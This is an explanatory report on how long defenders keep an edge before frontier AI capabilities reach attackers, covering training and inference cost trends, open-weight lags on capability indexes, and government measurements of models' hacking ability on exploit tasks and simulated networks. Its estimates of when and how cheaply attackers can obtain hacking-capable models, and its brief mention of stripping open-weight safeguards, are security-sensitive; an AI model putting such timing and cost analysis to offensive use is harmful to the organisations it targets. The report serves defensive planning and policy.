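# Estimating how long defenders have before frontier AI capabilities spread

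## What defenders' lead time is and where it comes from

Defenders' lead time is the period in which people who protect something (a company network, a hospital, a population's health) can use a new AI capability but would-be attackers cannot yet. It exists because new capabilities do not reach everyone at once. When a company trains a model that can do something no earlier model could, such as finding security holes in software faster than people can fix them, only that company and those it gives access can use the model for some months. Then other developers catch up, and eventually someone releases a model about as good for anyone to download. How long this takes, and how much defensive work can be done in that time, became a pressing question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders and withheld it from the public.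 *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares that kind of restricted access to a quarantine, which delays the spread of a disease but does not cure it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) private and customers send their requests to the developer's machines. The developer can therefore watch how people use the model, refuse some requests and cut a customer off. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run it on their own hardware and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get round its safeguards with further training or cleverly worded prompts.

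The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, though a frontier model could in principle be open-weight. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at four months in general ability in May 2026 and at six to seven months in hacking that October.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown only about 1.5-fold a year. The cost of a frontier training run therefore rises about 3.5-fold a year.

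By contrast, the cost of any level of ability that somebody has already reached falls over time. People often confuse the cost of running a model at that level with the cost of training one.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, is the most careful study of running costs. The researchers multiplied the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and October 2025 by the amount of text each model read and wrote during a benchmark, then fitted a trend with the score held constant. Among models that gave the best score for the money, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The researchers then kept only open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a factor of about three a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. On GPQA-Diamond, a set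 of hard science questions, the cost fell about 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear in the strongest models first, so the faster decline is probably the one that matters for defenders.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same estimate of "very roughly" five to ten times a year. In one of its examples, a model needed about 43 million tokens (word fragments) of output to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, in April 2025, and another model needed about 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained on the outputs of stronger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so the cost of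 real ability may be falling more slowly than the cost of a given test score. This caution applies to nearly all evidence of this kind.

Training costs have fallen too, though it is harder to tell by how much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, older research estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell about threefold a year, counting only the first and largest stage of training. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, counted the later stages as well, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computing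 so far. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Those numbers are uncertain. The slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold, and one commenter objected that later models are more likely to have been optimised for the benchmarks. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. With Epoch AI's figure for cheaper chips included, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $5 million in two years at the threefold rate, and little more than $100,000 at the twentyfold rate. Many more organisations could afford either amount, and small groups of private individuals could afford the lower one.

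Cheaper computing is only one way followers catch up. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), asks how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing can stay close. It can invent better methods, but the leaders also have talented researchers, and more computing for testing ideas. It can reproduce what the leaders did, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The developer can also train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Ho thinks this helps most and might cut the computing needed several-fold, but doubts that all three methods together make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If Ho is right, that would explain why followers tend to stay some months behind, without catching up or falling much further back.

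Hardware is a small obstacle by the end of this process. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer because small models are often tuned to the tests. Publication is the only step that economics does not determine, since even a model that is cheap to train becomes downloadable only if its developer decides to release it.

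### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown turned this process into a simple formal model before most of these figures existed. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing for training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys, *h(i)*, and algorithms determine the performance those operations produce, *f(i) = a(h(i))*. Both *h* and *a* improve with time. As they do, the budget needed for a given level of performance shrinks and more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance that a given budget buys also rises, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else. They call this the performance effect.

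Suppose a "Capability X" appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large investor reaches it at time 1, a middling company at time 2 and an individual at time 3, but the large investor stays ahead throughout and is far beyond X by time 3. So a handful of companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and they will usually have a better model by the time malicious actors get one with that capability. Pilz and colleagues saw a defensive use for this advantage, with leading models finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They called the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period".

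The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms and that people use only models they have trained themselves. None of these assumptions is true, as the authors note. Leading companies raise their budgets faster than others and publish less about their methods than they used to, which delays everyone behind them. But people who could never train a model can rent, download or steal one. If the large investor publishes its model's weights at time 1, the individual also has Capability X at time 1.

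A better model also stops being an advantage where performance hits a ceiling. Handwritten digit recognition, for example, has been solved since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better classifier. Near the ceiling, followers catch up, and defenders' only reliable advantage is being able to run more copies than attackers. In some fields, even a large advantage may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biology is one of them, where a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

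### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, draws a policy conclusion from the same two cost curves. Her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two targets for policy. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at the moment. Those models stay expensive, few companies build them, and a government can monitor them. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Reaching that level soon becomes cheap, however expensive it was at first. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that could help make smallpox remains dangerous after a better one comes out.

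Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. She replied with an analogy to nuclear nonproliferation, which works because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium. If the required amount and enrichment kept dropping every year, inspectors would start by monitoring a few large facilities and eventually have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would grow more invasive and less effective. In a related essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium, so denying access gains a few months at most, and a single breakthrough that makes training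 cheaper could undo it.

Toner proposes treating the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", and using it to make society harder to hurt. Delaying wide availability lengthens the buffer, which is why she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private. Seeing a capability coming sooner also lengthens it, because on her account the buffer can start with a clear forecast, before any model has the full ability. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability. Much of the work she has in mind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't need a frontier model.

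*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already sorted such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. It takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and covers the ways society can still break the chain from use to harm to wider damage. In one of its examples, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a firm's employees in order to get at its files. Avoidance here means making the staff's names and contact details hard to find. Defence includes training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the sensitive files. As a remedy, the firm can put some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files. For attacks on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

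Some of these measures depend more on timing than others. Finding and fixing a software flaw is most valuable before an attacker finds it, while a hospital generator is as useful after an open-weight release as before, as long as someone installed it in time.

That proviso is the approach's weak point, because some adaptation takes longer than any buffer is likely to last. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Toner herself conceded that a disaffected teenager could put a newly released model to use far sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators could work through their old code. Hospitals, utilities and ports adapt slowly, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, because they compete for scarce security staff, run old systems that they cannot easily take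 offline, and need people able to supervise a new tool before they can trust it.

The slowness of some defensive work mostly does not revive the case for permanent denial. A water utility may need ten years to replace its systems, but that does not make ten years of denial achievable, at least while the cost of a fixed capability falls as fast as the evidence suggests. Slow work therefore has to start on a forecast, long before the model exists, and the buffer suits only quicker jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to put their effort into resilience. They say governments have not done so because resilience needs legislators, agencies and funders to act together, whereas restricting a company may take a single executive order. Toner writes that she does not like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

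### The window and the lag

Judging which jobs are quick enough requires an estimate of defenders' lead time in months. This lead time, also called the window, runs from defenders' first effective use of a capability to the first date on which the attackers in question can use an equivalent one. It is narrower than Toner's buffer, which can start earlier, with a forecast. The lag is the measured time between one group of models reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it.

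People easily confuse defenders' lead time with the lag between closed and open models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a six-month lag as, on an optimistic reading, a window for defenders to prepare, and then asks who counts as a defender. In a hypothetical case, a closed model reaches some level of hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, a lag of eight months. If the developer gives defenders access in March and they need until May to get useful results, their lead time is four months. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights in June, their lead time against that service is one month, even though the lag between the models is still eight months.

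To estimate a window, then, somebody has to settle five things, and the order matters because each choice narrows the next.

1. Which capability? "Hacking" is too broad. Finding a flaw in a browser and taking over a whole company network are different skills, and open-weight models may reach them at different dates.
2. Which attackers? A state may train its own model or steal one. A criminal group may have to wait for a download, and a lone individual for a version that runs on a gaming card. One capability can therefore have several windows.
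3. Which starting date? Developers finish a model, notice what it can do and give defenders access on different days, and defenders get results later still. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may come to light only after wide release, in which case defenders get no head start at all.
4. Which routes? The attackers might build an equal model, download one, steal one or talk a rented one out of its safeguards. The window closes with the earliest of these that they can actually take, so a precise estimate for open-weight models is of little use if theft comes first.
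5. Which defensive jobs? Each has its own duration, and it has to run from the same starting date. Four months may be plenty for fixing a flaw in a program that updates itself over the internet, and nowhere near enough for replacing the control system of a water plant.

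## Measuring how far open-weight and rival models trail in general ability

The lag in general ability is the easiest to measure because nearly every notable model is tested on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, while far fewer are tested on hacking or biology. Most estimates of defenders' lead time therefore start from the general lag. The same method works for narrower skills when there are enough scores.

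### Matching scores to dates

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a scale on which both groups of models have scores.
2. Note an open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public.
3. Find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high.
4. Subtract the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's.

The date in step 2 is easy to get wrong because a company may sell access to a model before releasing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model was in effect closed until the weights came out, so the date of their release is what matters to an attacker who needs an unrestricted copy.

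The choice of scale matters more. No single benchmark works for long, since the best models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains the idea in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each model has one unknown, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty *D*, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope *s*, which is how steeply scores rise around that point. With the usual S-shaped curve, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

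score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Epoch AI's software searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the recorded scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for it have little influence on its estimated capability. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

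A single number can hide how much a model's performance varies across tasks, though. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 found it level with the best US models at writing fast code for graphics chips. It still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, is a good example. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table of May 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so the lag is 153 days, or about five months. The best score before that November was 150.2, from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, so no earlier model had matched Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro is still the first match in Epoch AI's table of August 2026, where Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, less than a point above GPT-5 Pro's 150.3.

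Five months is probably a slight underestimate, because Gemini 3 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6. Counting from GPT-5 Pro, which was slightly worse than Kimi K2.6, gives 6.4 months. scaling01 recommends reporting both figures, or fitting a smooth trend to each group of models and measuring the distance between the trends.

### What the published intervals add

Epoch AI gives an interval with each score. In May, the interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag would be 8.4 months at the bottom of that range, where GPT-5 would be the earliest model to match it, and zero at the top, where no earlier model would have matched it.

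A range of zero to eight months is close to useless, and it is wider than it should be because the models share much of the error. Epoch AI gets its intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the benchmark scores at random, with repeats, and refitting the whole scale each time. A redraw that stretches the top of the scale raises all the best models together, and raising them by the same amount does not change which models match each other. In May, the upper limits for Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were all between 7.6 and 7.9 points above their scores, as one would expect if the same redraws had raised all three.

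The August table lists no interval for GPT-5, presumably because Epoch AI held it at 150 in every redraw. Kimi K2.6's interval in that table is only 149.4 to 152.6, and the same exercise gives a lag of 5.0 to 8.4 months. (More benchmark results may also have helped, and allowing for error in Gemini 3 Pro's own score would widen the range a little.)

Epoch AI avoids the problem in its headline estimate by comparing models within each redraw. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of redraws, and the lag is measured from the most recent record-holder it has caught up with. Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months. The 5% threshold is generous to open-weight models, and when Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months. Four months is the better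 figure for a defender who wants the earliest plausible date, and six months is better for one who wants a best guess.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, was three months. I would not read much into the rise to four months, because the older figure averages almost three years of data and the newer one averages only five months of data.

### Months and points

Epoch AI also reports the capability gap, the difference in score on a given date. It averaged 7 points in the October 2025 estimate and 8 in the one from May 2026. If the frontier advances steadily, the two measures have a simple relation:

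lag in months = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points represents just under seven months of progress. This is close to the strict estimate of six months and is another reason to treat four months as the low end.

Because of this relation, the lag and the gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose the frontier gains 8 points a year and open-weight models are six months behind. The gap is then 4 points. If the frontier speeds up to 16 points a year while the lag shrinks to four months, the gap grows to more than 5 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar speed-up, with the best scores rising about 90% faster from April 2024. At that pace, the same lag means a gap almost twice as large as before. The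 claims that open-weight models are falling further behind and that they are catching up may therefore both be right, the first in points and the second in months, but defenders' lead time depends on the lag in months.

### Why estimates run from one month to ten

Several other people have measured the lag and got quite different results. Comparing their figures for the same models removes differences in timing, so the differences that remain come mostly from the choice of tests.

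Two estimates use indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the developer yaroslavvb applied the date-matching method to the company's Intelligence Index in June 2026. Of 324 open-weight models, the 23 that had beaten every earlier open-weight model had lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Raschka found that several flagship models trailed by roughly two to six months on the day their weights came out, including Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon Ergo by 175. For *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis built its own composite of tests and ran most of the tests itself.

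| Open-weight model | ECI, strict match | Artificial Analysis | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 5.0 months | no figure | 4.8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 months | 1.2–1.6 months (Intelligence Index), 3.1 months (Progress Index) | under 1.2 months |

The ECI column uses the August scores. The last entry is based on Kimi K3 scoring higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite when Fable 5 was 37 days old.

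Kimi K3 could be one month behind or more than four, depending on the test. Much of the difference is probably due to coding. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with weights the company chose by hand, and reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post by the AI company Doubleword, examines 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures separately. It finds that the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately and the average stayed just under five months throughout. Epoch AI found a longer lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have had in mind when they trained their models.

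That last result fits a wider pattern. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from their training data, but they cannot easily do either when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong study from May 2026 by Håvard Ihle and others, tested how much this matters. It set thresholds on nine public and eight private benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the recent lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

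The public figure agrees well with Epoch AI's, but the private one may be somewhat too high. To keep secret questions from the developer, testers often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, and these companies sometimes run the models slightly badly. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have inflated closed models' scores. Not every model had been tested on every benchmark, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings to accept, and the human researchers overruled it in some cases. None of these problems seems big enough to explain why the private lag is nearly twice the public one, and people who use the models also report a wider gap than public scores suggest. The SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable 5 for daily work after Kimi K3 had beaten it on the team's own composite. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects,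 presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones, though he calls their models "genuinely strong".

The measured lag is also too short because closed developers often finish a model months before they release it, and all these estimates start from the release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, which would mean that 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add several months to the lag, but not to most defenders' lead time, because a hospital, for example, cannot use a model that is still inside the company.

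### How long a level of ability stays exclusive

All these methods except the threshold method start from an open-weight model and work backward. A defender wants to know how long it will be after a closed model comes out before anyone can download its equal. The two answers differ because models improve in jumps. By the date-matching method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, but it was slightly worse, and no open-weight model fully matched Gemini 3 Pro until Kimi K3 came out the following July.

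Epoch AI's August table has enough data to calculate the lag for every closed model that set a record in or after September 2024 and was matched by an open-weight model by July 2026.

| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
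| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

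The median lag is about seven months, and the range is roughly four to nine. Individual rows are unreliable. For example, the shortest lag, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depends on a margin of 0.1 points and would have been 6.0 months without that match. Some earlier lags were much longer. Reaching GPT-4's level took 16 months on the same scale, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the private benchmark WeirdML, also found that open-weight models needed more than a year to reach it.

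The table contains only lags that have ended, so seven months is still not quite a forecast. When Kimi K3 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro had already gone 4.4 months without an open-weight equal, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 had none either. Among recent closed models, the short lags end first, so an average of only the ended lags is too low. *How far behind are open models* addresses this by dating each lag by the open-weight model that ended it, so that recent lags can be compared with earlier ones. This method measures how long the gaps closing today have lasted, which can differ widely from how long the gaps opening today will last. In July 2026, looking back from Kimi K3 gave about five months, while scaling01's extension of the trend of Chinese models to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview gave 11 months from that model's announcement, with a 90% range of about nine to 14.

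Later data from Raschka show the same effect on a scale where open-weight models do better. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that matched it. It had also passed Fable 5, which was then 148 days old. A defender who started work with Fable 5 in June could therefore have had almost five months before an open-weight model overtook it. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Because the lag grows between releases, an average over all days, like Epoch AI's, tends to be longer than the lag on release day.

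The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and report that the time open-weight models took to match each era's first leading model halved from one era to the next. That time was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months for models that act as agents. But this trend has only three data points and rests on a choice of eras, models and tests. Ihle found that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Given these conflicting results and Doubleword's flat average, I think the safest assumption is that the lag is unchanged.

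### Chinese developers and home computers

The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since mid-2024, so the lag of Chinese models behind US ones is now nearly the same as the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. When Ihle and others repeated their analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the gap changed little from July 2024 onward but was notably larger before then, when Meta's Llama models led the open-weight group. In Raschka's comparison for December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the leading US one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

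The two lags can still differ, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026 and available only through the company's servers, scored 153.6 on Epoch AI's August scale. It was 5.2 months behind the US frontier at release, while the best open-weight model at the time, at 151.0, was 6.0 months behind. A Chinese intelligence service might have access to such a model before anyone can download an equal. The open-weight lag therefore overestimates how long some states need to get frontier capabilities and underestimates how long people with only a home computer need.

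Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, while a high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes. An individual therefore has to rent data-centre hardware or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this wait at six to twelve months for gaming cards, and its newer scores suggest that it has not got shorter. Qwen 3.6 35B, which fits on such a card when compressed, scored 145.0 in April 2026. The earliest closed models at that level date from April 2025, so the lag was almost exactly a year, though given the uncertainty in the score it could be anywhere from eight to 16 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size from the same month, was more than 15 months behind. Compression also usually reduces ability slightly, so a year is probably a fair central guess for an attacker with one good gaming card.

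### What the gap in computing power implies

Developers of open-weight models train with far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5, which has about the same ECI score, took about 6.6 × 10^25, by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. By these estimates, DeepSeek reached about the same level with roughly a seventh of the computing power, but more than eight months later.

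A simple model shows what such a disadvantage does to the lag. Suppose the leader always has *r* times as much computing as the follower. Suppose also that each side's effective computing, meaning operations multiplied by how well its methods use them, grows by a factor *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its effective computing has grown by a factor of *r*, so

lag in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

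Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as productive every year, *g* is 15, and a follower with a tenth of the compute is ten months behind. If the twentyfold guess from the LessWrong post on catch-up progress is closer to the truth, *g* is 100 and the lag is six months. Both lags are within the range that people have measured, which is some evidence that the model isn't badly wrong. A follower that also saves compute through distillation would be even closer.

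Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leaders' computing power and the followers', leaders would struggle to lengthen it through computing power alone. If the ratio stays at ten, the lag stays the same, however much both sides spend. Doubling the lag would mean raising the ratio from ten to a hundred. If the leaders' computing power grew fivefold a year and the followers' fourfold, the lag would lengthen by at most about a month a year. Faster progress in methods would shorten the lag even if the ratio didn't change.

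The model leaves out much, including how quickly methods leak from one developer to another. Still, it may help explain why the leaders' extra computing did not produce a growing margin from the second half of 2025 onwards, which Lambert finds surprising in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. If the ratio was not widening quickly, the model predicts no such growth. Lambert thinks the long-run path depends more on economics than on ability. Closed developers can spend their revenue on more computing, and he thinks they could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. An open-weight developer whose income did not keep up would fall further behind, or might stop publishing its weights.

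## Measuring the lag in hacking ability

The lag in general ability is only a rough guide to the lag in hacking, because a developer can improve a model's hacking much faster than its other abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Both have the same base model, according to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*, so all the improvement came from later stages of training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a web browser, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose only from 54.7% to 62.5%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to work on safeguards.

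A defender who relied on the lag in general ability could overestimate or underestimate the lag in hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but level in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Kimi K3, by contrast, lagged further in hacking than in general ability. It was within weeks of the best closed models on some general tests, but it never gained full control of a target when British and American evaluators asked it to attack a browser. The best US models did so on about half of the tasks.

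### Short tasks and a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the hacking lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used two kinds of test.

The first is a set of short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks to compare the results with older ones. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and eight need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four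 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use at most 100 million tokens. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

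DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was released. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for V4-Pro on long attacks.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because these ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

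In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months. The short tasks support its conclusion that the gap has narrowed. The range results support it less clearly, since a lag of nearly seven months falls within the six to ten months found earlier. AISI also warns against projecting the new figure forward. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 and earlier, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, in April.

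Cost also matters because an attacker can run a cheaper model more often. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this would be little help if it stalled at the same step every time. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. The true costs may differ because AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services.

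### CAISI's scale and the joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI reached its four-month figure for GLM-5.2 with different tests. Like Epoch AI, it used item response theory, but it gave every task the same slope. It reports ability in points, and a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should succeed about 91% of the time. The hacking scale is separate from the general one and draws on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive (285 difficult puzzles from a training site for hackers) and two older benchmarks. Both this scale and AISI's short tasks matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which makes four months fairly credible for GLM-5.2, at least for contained problems.

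The individual scores vary more. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits (programs that use a flaw to do something the attacker wants), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On the puzzles, it solved 39.3%, against 48.4% and 65.6%. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles, with 70.5%, but scored well below it on ExploitBench, with 40.7%. Even the best closed models rank differently on different skills, so the date from which to measure the lag also depends on the skill.

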